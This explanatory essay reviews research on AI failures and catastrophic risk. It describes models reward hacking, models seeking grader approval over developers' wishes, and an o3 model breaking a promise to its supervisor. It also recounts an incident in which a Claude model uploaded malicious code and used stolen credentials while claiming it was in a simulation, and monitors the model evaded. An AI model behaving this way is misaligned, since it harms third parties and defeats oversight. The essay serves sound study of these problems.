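In a conversation with Seth Baum that summer, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, explicitly linked these problems to catastrophe (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). He said that if a system more powerful than humans had the same problems, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing". His disagreement with people who worried about those scenarios was about tactics. He thought researchers make progress when they can suspect a problem, test for it and try again, and they can only run tests on systems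 that exist. Researchers could work on the robot's problems without believing in superintelligence, and Oren Etzioni, who had attacked Bostrom's warnings, praised the paper.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Real failures are better evidence than hypothetical ones, and some fit the flawed-reward explanation well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer. Other failures seem to have different causes. Summer Yue's email agent apparently lost an instruction, and a chatbot that gives the wrong closing time for the polls may lack the correct information. It is fair to say that many failures come from flawed rewards, but saying that most do would be a guess, because none of the research discussed here measures the share.

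If different failures have a common source inside a model, training the model into one fault might produce others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a case of this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it.

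As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, saying that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. Another model judged its answers to a selected set of such questions and rated 20 per cent of them misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The misaligned share was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

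Control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so the extra training alone did not cause it. Training on the same insecure code also did not have the effect when the user had explicitly asked for security holes, for example to teach a class, so that only the apparent intention behind the code differed. Other teams have produced the effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40 per cent.

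These results are good evidence that separate kinds of misbehaviour are connected inside a model. Betley and colleagues suggest that the same internal features may drive many of them, and other researchers have found a "toxic persona" feature that this sort of training strengthens. The results are weaker evidence for the shared-cause argument, because no flawed grader was involved. The researchers supplied bad examples, and the model learned more from them than anyone intended.

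Betley and colleagues also describe the harm as "non-goal-directed", whereas most stories of AI catastrophe require a system that is pursuing a goal. They accept that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as "broad (yet uneven)" across questions. They used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

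### When cheating spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a result that fits the argument more closely, because it starts with reward hacking. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders had no access to Claude's internals or to Anthropic's training methods, so in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the British government's AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with models that anyone can download.

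The researchers used four models of different sizes, two from the Olmo family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, and a set of programming problems with three deliberate loopholes in the scoring. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the researchers had already trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts describing them. Then they let each model practise on the problems.

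All four models learned to cheat from the prompts under most settings, despite being asked not to, and both Olmo models learned to cheat from the invented documents. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Averaged over six tests, the document-trained models that had learned to cheat misbehaved between 5.7 and 12.8 per cent of the time. Nearly 11 of the worst model's 12.8 percentage points came from a single test, in which it framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time. A comparison model with the loopholes closed had also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which makes the worst score harder to interpret. In a further version that combined prompts and documents, the largest GPT-OSS model became better behaved.

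In two of the four models, misbehaviour rose once the model had read the invented documents, before it had practised cheating. Anthropic had seen no such rise. Reading about cheating may therefore account for part of the effect in those two models. Golechha and colleagues confirm that reward hacking can come with other misbehaviour in models besides Claude, but they do not show that it reliably does, and they could not establish what determines whether the two occur together.

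### Learning what the grader wants

A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards, and then do it, would be a more general problem than one that has learned a single cheat. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to a well-aligned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

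Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They made two copies of it. One copy they trained on invented documents according to which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. For the other copy they swapped the two preferences. Then they gave both copies the same job and compared them:

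gap = R(grader wants A, leadership wants B) − R(grader wants B, leadership wants A)

Here R is how often the model does A. The gap is near zero if the model ignores both parties, negative if it sides with its developers, and positive if it sides with the grader. The two parties have to want opposite things, because when the documents mentioned only one party's wishes, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same, which made the comparison useless.

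Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from one long training run. In the most telling test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the rates were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

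They also tested choices with no moral weight, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late versions of the model followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the early ones did. The model's behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear in some tests and doubtful in others, and the researchers don't know why.

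This experiment gives the strongest evidence that the gap persists, because it follows one model as its training continues. The model's tendency to favour the grader grew over the run, likely because, as the bleach example suggests, pleasing the grader is rewarded in almost every training task. Reward hacking seems to strengthen the same tendency. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, its average gap in favour of the grader on one aspect of coding style was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the rise was much smaller, from 2 to 15.

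This is limited evidence about models in use. The o3 versions came from a run without safety training, and the tests mostly involved coding, where reward-seeking is likely to be strongest. More training is also not quite the same as more capability.

### Does the damage grow?

Four incidents at Anthropic show what can happen when a more capable model has a known fault. Anthropic published an assessment of them in the second half of 2026. In each incident, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test, and its instructions said the target was simulated and had no internet access. An outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly, so the models could reach the real internet.

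In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where people get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't.

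Anthropic identified two faults: recklessness in pursuing a task, and a bias towards reading evidence in ways that let the task continue. It had reported milder forms of both in earlier models, and it concluded that the incidents were more severe but not a new kind of misalignment. This is close to what the third step of the argument predicts.

In a simulated repeat of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Faults can evidently become rarer as models improve, but the expected harm also depends on how much damage each failure does. A drop from 80 to 30 per cent cuts the failure rate by a factor of nearly three, so the expected harm would still rise if the newer models' failures did more than three times the damage. Anthropic measured only the failure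 rate, and it doubts how well its simulation predicts behaviour in the real world.

Anthropic also looked for the source of the biased reasoning and did not find a single one. The bias did not increase during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. So a flawed reward may not be the cause, even though the small and large failures look alike.

### From a flawed goal to seizing power

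A stolen password is a long way from the end of civilisation. The usual bridge between them is the instrumental convergence thesis about power-seeking. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the bridge does not hold. David Thorstad is a philosopher, and the paper separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
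- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control of its future permanently.

Only the last of these leads to an existential catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank for it, even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter too. An AI system would have to care so little about those other things that it was willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goals.

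Thorstad accepts that flawed rewards produce flawed goals. For example, a simulated agent rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible put a bucket over its head. But flaws vary in severity, and a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The extreme cases tend to assume a machine that interprets instructions crudely and literally, such as Stuart Russell's imagined superintelligence, which is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Language models understand instructions better than that. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

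That last piece of evidence is weak because it shows only what a model says about a plan when asked, and the experiments above show that models can understand a rule and still break it. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned about what the grader would want, and broke its promise. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the target look more real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but continued its attack, and it stopped only when the evidence that the target was real was unambiguous.

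Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad examines the leading attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and the power of a state is a measure of how well the agent can expect to do from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

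V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is an average over the different rewards the agent might have. They proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of assigning the rewards.

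Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room, where it can choose between two others. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes, and in four of them the highest reward is in the room. So an agent seeking the highest reward would enter the room and avoid shutdown in most of these cases.

Thorstad raises three objections. First, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without disempowering anybody. Second, its result is easy to manipulate. If designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as ones where the agent counts sheep, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there and stay. Third, the number of possible goals of each kind is weak evidence of which goals a real system will have. There are many more ways to hurt an old woman than to help her across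 the road, but it isn't luck that most people would rather help.

I think the objection about counting goals is right about the theorem, so the remaining dispute is about what training actually produces. The evidence on that is mixed. Training does not pick goals at random, but in o3 it seems to have strengthened one particular stand-in, the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues suggest that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize control of the reward process itself. They did not observe this, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task in its four incidents.

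The evidence partly supports the third step of the argument. The same faults have persisted in more capable models, and in at least some cases they have done more damage. A reckless agent with access to a power grid could do great harm without seeking power over anyone. But nobody has observed a flawed reward producing the extreme disregard for human interests that Thorstad's third claim requires, and the step to permanent disempowerment still rests on theory.

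### Do the lessons carry over?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for many years, accepts a much more pessimistic version of the first three steps. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI argues that superintelligent AI would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that building it with anything like current methods should be expected to cause human extinction. MIRI puts its hope in a drastic policy response.

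MIRI thinks that AI systems with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to systems far beyond that level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. If general intelligence made a similar jump, researchers would have few intermediate systems whose small failures they could learn from. A safety method that had worked on weaker systems would face its first serious test on a system that nobody could correct afterwards.

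Go is an imperfect guide because a program can play millions of games against itself and always knows who won, while running a company or a laboratory gives much slower and less certain feedback. But the objection holds even if the jump is less sudden than it was in Go, as long as methods stop working at some point and the failure is too severe to learn from.

Critch and Krueger (2020) make a more moderate version of the point in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They think solutions to present problems, such as the safety of self-driving cars, could help prevent extinction if those solutions also work on more powerful systems. Solutions that do not generalise "could yield a false sense of security". On this view, a fix that works on today's systems can leave people worse off than no fix, because they may trust a dangerous system they would otherwise have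 kept switched off.

There are several small, recent examples of methods that failed on stronger models. Emergent misalignment was almost absent in weaker models, so a company that tested the insecure code only on those would have judged the data safe. When a prompt included a grader's preference, capable models, including GPT-5.5, could recognise it as a test and choose the answer that would look good, so Højmark and colleagues had to plant beliefs through training instead. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how severely misaligned Mythos 5 was. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would also have missed the incident, because it was misled by the model's insistence that everything was simulated.

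Reward-seeking is especially hard to train away. Developers usually correct an unwanted behaviour by training on examples where it earns a low score. But a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will score well on those examples too, so the training doesn't penalise its reward-seeking.

Defenders of studying small failures can reply that all these shortcomings were found in systems that people could still correct. This is Amodei's loop of testing and trying again, and it has produced some remedies. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Betley and colleagues report that further training on fairly few harmless examples noticeably reduces emergent misalignment, even when the examples come from an unrelated field. Researchers have also tried telling a model during training that a cheat is allowed,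 so that it doesn't learn to associate the cheat with defying its developers. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly helps but can still have undesirable effects elsewhere.

Understanding why a failure happens may also stay useful longer than any particular fix. Closing a loophole in a scorer helps with that scorer. The finding that identical code affects a model differently in training depending on whether the user asked for it is about how models learn, so it is more likely to apply to the next model. But findings do not always transfer, even between systems of the same period. Golechha and colleagues ran much the same training on four existing models and got different results.

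The case for the fourth step is therefore good across a few generations of models but weakens over many. If a fix had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each new generation, it would have only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten. Researchers can cope with those odds by retesting every fix on each generation, provided that the steps between generations stay small and failures remain visible. Amodei and colleagues anticipated in 2016 that failures might not stay visible. They proposed trip wires, which are weaknesses deliberately left in a system's surroundings that raise an alarm if the system exploits them, but warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise and avoid them while doing harm in less obvious ways.

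## Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

According to the argument from accumulation, ordinary harms from AI weaken society, and a weakened society is more likely to suffer a catastrophe or fail to recover from one. Malnutrition similarly makes a child more likely to die of measles, even though the two have different causes. Because the ordinary harms and the catastrophe don't need a common technical cause, the claim could be true even if researchers solved reward hacking. The evidence for it has to come from societies, particularly from how fast they take damage and how well they repair it.

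Researchers have described three main ways that present harms could add up to a catastrophe. In the first, AI makes another danger worse, such as nuclear war. In the second, AI makes the world so fragile that it collapses after a shock. In the third, people slowly lose their influence over the institutions they depend on, without any shock.

### AI as a risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord calls anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, an "existential risk factor". A war between great powers, for example, might not threaten humanity's survival by itself, but it could push them to use nuclear or biological weapons. Ord also counts a permanent repressive regime as an existential catastrophe, because it would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

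In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen apply this idea to AI that already exists. They published the paper in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, so they write mostly about recommendation algorithms, surveillance and cyberattacks. The main pathways in their diagram are as follows.

| Effect of present AI | What follows | Existential risk it could raise |
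|---|---|---|
| Countries compete for the lead in AI | Developers skip safety work, and tension between great powers grows | Uncontrolled advanced AI, nuclear war, biological war |
| Social media algorithms spread false and divisive content | The public and politicians find it harder to agree on a response | Pandemics, climate change |
| Governments watch their citizens with AI | Rulers gain power that citizens cannot take back | Permanent repressive regime |
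| Technology companies gain wealth and influence | Lobbying weakens regulation | Any risk that needs a political response |
| Malicious people use AI to design pathogens | An attacker releases one | Engineered pandemic |
| Training AI models uses a lot of energy | Emissions rise | Climate change |

Social media could make a future pandemic worse. Companies earn money by holding users' attention, and angry or alarming posts hold it well, so their algorithms promote such posts. During Covid-19, false claims about vaccines spread widely this way. The death toll of a pandemic depends partly on how many people agree to quarantine, wear masks and get vaccinated, so a distrustful public would fare worse against a deadlier virus. Each step is plausible, though some of the rumours would have spread without the algorithms.

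An arrow in such a diagram can stand for a large effect or a negligible one. For the climate pathway, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model emitted 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than a hundred-millionth of the world's yearly emissions. Models have grown enormously since then, but someone would still have to estimate the size of the effect. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank rivalry between states as the most important effect because it bears on five of the six dangers they consider, but they call such comparisons "speculative at best". They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so they identify ways present AI could raise existential risk but don't establish that it does so on balance.

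Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue more broadly in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that ongoing harms, catastrophic risks and existential risks are "deeply intertwined". In some of their examples, a harm grows, as when disinformation gets so bad that people no longer agree on what is real. In others, one problem makes another more likely. For example, a company racing its competitors spends too little on security, its model leaks, and a malicious person gets hold of it. They also warn that people who ignore ongoing harms get used to them and may "drift into danger".

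How to prevent a catastrophe depends on how present harms relate to it. If disinformation is growing into a catastrophe, people have to reduce disinformation. If a race between companies leads to a leak, better security could prevent the leak even while the race continues. The warning about getting used to harm is a claim about psychology, and small harms can also make people more careful, as when OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

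### Accumulative and decisive risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a sudden loss of control to a superintelligence. Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where no single emission matters much but the total does.

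An accumulative catastrophe starts with many lesser systems that each disturb only part of society, whereas a decisive one starts with a single system that can reach nearly everything. The smaller disturbances interact, and as they accumulate, society gets worse at correcting them. This overlaps with gradual loss of control, but it can happen without any system escaping anyone's control.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a thought experiment set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040 these harms have been building up for years. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and laboratories with little expertise use AI to make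 pathogens deadlier. Democracies watch their citizens much as autocracies do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Civilisation is still standing at this point. Then the collapse begins:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
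2. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI-driven manipulation, collapse.
3. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order.
4. AI systems make more errors in the unfamiliar conditions, and the failures spread to hospitals and communications.
5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

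The scenario shows clearly how separate harms could make one another worse, but it is less convincing about the shock itself. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile world. A simultaneous attack on three continents is not modest, though, and might devastate a healthy world too. Finding out what the earlier harms contributed would require comparing the same attack with and without them.

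The scenario also ends in war and dysfunction without explaining why the survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered from Covid-19, partly because the same connections let scientists in different countries share data and companies ship vaccines across borders.

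### A toy calculation

A small change in resilience could still matter a great deal, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a severe shock, such as a pandemic or a major war, comes with a probability of 5 per cent a year, and society has a 2 per cent chance of failing to recover from it. The chance of collapse in any one year is then 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 per cent. Over 50 years it comes to:

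1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

If ordinary harms from AI raise the chance of failing to recover to 10 per cent, the same formula gives a risk of about 22 per cent. That is more than four times the earlier risk, even though shocks are no more frequent and no AI system has attacked anyone.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Yearly chance of a severe shock | Chance of failing to recover | Chance of collapse within 50 years |
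|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1%, because AI helps with recovery | About 2.5% |
| 5% | 2% | About 5% |
| 5% | Rises steadily from 2% to 10% | About 14% |
| 5% | 10% from the start | About 22% |
| 10%, because AI also causes shocks | 10% from the start | About 39% |

Historians could roughly estimate how often severe shocks occur, once they agreed on what counts as severe. Nobody knows how to measure the chance of failing to recover from one, because no global civilisation has ever collapsed. Our survival so far is weak evidence about that chance. Even with a 10 per cent chance of failure each time, a society would have better than even odds of surviving six shocks in a row, which at this rate would take about 120 years. Nobody knows whether AI raises or lowers the chance of failure, let alone by how much. The calculation shows that resilience could matter enormously, but not that the real risk is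 close to 22 per cent.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without any shock. It begins with why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions need people. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter even more, and we have never seen how the institutions behave without it.

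Firms need workers, so workers earn money to spend on what they want. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want.

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive. AI could also replace the soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the need for citizens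 that helped to create them.

Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems wrote, spread and responded to most of what circulates, a destructive ideology could survive without human followers.

People might see all this coming and still fail to stop it. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose out to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure. A remedy in one area can also make the problem worse in another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, people could afford to live, but they would depend on the government for that income when it no longer needed their taxes or labor.

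Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Critch and Russell (2023) tell a similar, earlier story in *TASRA*. Automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that can run without people. For years it supplies the world with cheap goods. By the time people realise that it is using up their farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on it too much to switch it off easily.

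Many of the steps toward gradual disempowerment are benefits, so it is not quite a case of present harms adding up. A firm that automates its accounts can lower its prices, and a lonely person who talks to a chatbot gets a patient listener. Reducing fraud, bias and errors could speed up the process, since people hand over more work to systems they trust. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

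### Do the harms compound, or do societies adapt?

Whether small harms accumulate depends on how quickly society repairs them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year AI adds one unit of damage and society repairs 10 per cent of the existing damage. The damage levels off at ten units, where repair balances the new harm. If the rate of repair falls to 2 per cent, it levels off at 50. Damage therefore grows indefinitely only if the harms keep increasing or weaken society's ability to make repairs.

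*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) suggests how AI might weaken that ability. A company that replaces junior staff with AI saves money immediately, but experts learn their trade in junior jobs. Years later, fewer people can check and maintain the systems everyone relies on. This assumes AI systems will keep needing expert supervision. If they eventually maintain themselves, a shortage of experts will matter less for repairs, but society will need people even less, which worries Kulveit and colleagues.

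Societies have repaired some slow harms of this sort. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. No single meal contains enough to notice, but lead builds up in the body and damages mental health, and widespread damage could undermine institutions that need mentally healthy people. Regulators test food and keep lead out of it, which they can do because scientists know how to measure lead and what it does. Nobody can yet measure a society's dependence on AI nearly as precisely.

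Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for limits on AI, among other demands. Jedlička also considers a uniform worldwide decline unlikely, since the European Union, with its stronger social protection, may absorb job losses better than the United States.

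This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's account allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss the hope that governments, markets and culture will keep one another in check. They answer that influence between institutions can also do damage, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. They also think a government with advanced AI might predict a revolt and stop it early.

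Fighting back also doesn't guarantee recovery. The Luddites lost, and later workers did better largely because factories still needed them, a need that AI might remove. Jedlička accepts that a revolt could strengthen the people in power if they suppress it, and open conflict would itself be a severe shock. Jedlička also warns of survivorship bias, since people may trust society to correct itself only because they live in one that has managed to so far.

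Whether present harms add up to a catastrophe depends largely on speed. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that AI disrupts jobs and skills faster than schools, retraining schemes and governments can respond. People who see AI as a normal technology expect slower change and more time to build resilience. Counting speakers can't settle which side is right, but people can observe how fast the changes happen.

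### Could any observation refute the account?

A supporter of the accumulation argument can explain almost any outcome. If a crisis passes, they can call the recovery temporary. If the economy booms, they can say the boom may be hiding a loss of human influence, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. Kasirzadeh responds to a related objection, that the account is too complex to be useful, by arguing that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should monitor how harms interact and look for early warning signs. But Kasirzadeh leaves open how to combine many small risks into one estimate and how to set the thresholds, and nobody can show that society has stayed below a threshold that wasn't set in advance.

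Parts of the account are easier to test. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of dependence on AI. It predicts that human skill will drop abruptly once AI passes a certain level of ability, and that if people then lose access to AI, skill will return much more slowly than it declined. After delegating a skill to AI for ten years, a society would need centuries of practice to regain it, according to the model. That is hard to believe of skills that people can relearn from books and recordings. A trial in which programmers or doctors worked without AI for some months would give at least a first indication of how quickly skill returns.

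Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring labour's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much of popular culture people still create. The results could count against their theory. If AI took over most paid work but ordinary people kept their incomes and political influence for decades, the claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need people would look wrong. If the theory is right, however, people might not find out until they have lost the power to act on it.

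Researchers have begun to measure disempowerment in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real exchanges with AI models and found a potential for disempowerment in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The potential was minimal in software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. Actual disempowerment was rarer than the potential for it. This is useful evidence about people who rely on chatbots, but not about whether governments and firms are becoming less dependent on people.

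Ordinary disasters could test resilience more directly. If reliance on AI makes societies fragile, regions that rely on it more should recover more slowly from similar floods, blackouts or epidemics, after allowing for differences in wealth. If they recover faster, the toy calculation should use a lower chance of failure.

### Would it apply to any disruptive technology?

Much of the argument would also apply to earlier technologies and industries. People spread false news through print and radio long before social media, and Critch and Russell compare a future AI industry with the oil and tobacco industries, which governments found hard to restrain. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats AI as the latest wave of "creative destruction", in which new technology displaces old businesses and jobs. Earlier waves caused similar fears and went on to raise productivity and living standards. If AI resembles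 them, their record is evidence against a high risk of collapse, but it isn't conclusive. A technology can bring benefits for generations while its harms build up, as fossil fuels did.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could replace people in nearly all mental work. People still had to know what to calculate with a calculator and write the pamphlets that a printing press copied, but AI can increasingly do that work too. When earlier machines took over a task, workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI can do those as well, workers may have no tasks left to move to.

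This reply is specific to AI, but it assumes AI that can replace people almost everywhere, and employers still need people for a great deal of work. The harms that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe are already here, but most of them have older equivalents. So the best evidence for the accumulation argument comes from the harms that are least distinctive to AI. That weakens the case for treating these harms as a special AI problem, though not the case for reducing them, since a country that can restart its power grid quickly is safer whether or not the next attacker uses AI.

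## Safeguards meant to serve against both

People who worry about storms and people who worry about a hostile superintelligence can both support funding a power grid that restarts quickly, without agreeing on which danger is greater. This practical argument for grouping ordinary and extraordinary threats applies only to safeguards that reduce both, and many popular proposals mainly reduce one.

### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

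Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who made this argument in *Bridging the Gap*, took the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law. They credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible in 1948, when countries could accept a list of rights even though they disagreed about where rights come from.

Such an agreement makes sense only under two conditions. The underlying disagreement must be hard to resolve, either because nobody expects an answer soon or because people lack the time to argue it through. Both sides must also want to solve the same urgent practical problem. The dispute over superintelligence seems to meet the first condition, since the decisive evidence might come only from building a superintelligence. Urgency is easier to contest. Stix and Maas openly assume it, and someone who expects AI to develop slowly could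 reasonably prefer to finish the argument first.

They also argue from historical examples that divided experts have less influence on governments. In 2003 a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced nanotechnology to a caricature, and the field missed a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to agreed policy goals, won over officials and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A few chosen cases can't show that unity decided the outcome. The missile scientists also shared a theory of how nuclear deterrence works, so their success supports the case for full agreement more than the case for incomplete agreement.

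Stix and Maas think both camps could support policies such as rules on military AI, caution about publishing research that others could misuse, protection against disinformation, and limits on tools for surveillance and manipulation. People with near-term concerns want those limits to protect privacy, while people with long-term concerns fear that one generation could use the tools to impose its values on all later generations.

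An agreement like this can break down without warning, because nobody has worked out where the two sides' reasons diverge. Suppose both camps support testing models before release, and a new model passes every test for bias and fraud but proves unusually good at evading its monitors. One camp might release it, while the other would not. Stix and Maas also warn that a quick deal on one policy can end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The parties may also agree only on something as vague as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. With a certification scheme that named specific safety tests, companies would at least know what to do.

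### Who belongs to the field

Researchers have to build the shared safeguards, and the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and whom governments consult. For this reason, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* against defining AI safety by catastrophe alone. Under their definition, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes research on biased software but excludes, for example, research on how AI could give people new forms of political representation, which aims to do good rather than prevent harm.

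They want a definition to explain what the field's existing projects have in common and to help reduce harm. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on today's models, so a definition that mentions only future catastrophes would exclude much of what safety researchers do. It would also hide the causes that ordinary and extraordinary threats share. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from.

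To judge which definition would reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine several research communities. One ranks every project by how much harm it is expected to prevent. Another considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, so it overlooks projects that would prevent a lot of present harm and doesn't consult the people who know about them. It also requires anyone who experiments on current models to explain why the results will apply to future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that mostly researchers who already fear catastrophe will do this, so two teams could run similar experiments and only one would count as doing safety research. Companies could also talk about distant dangers while resisting rules on the products they sell now.

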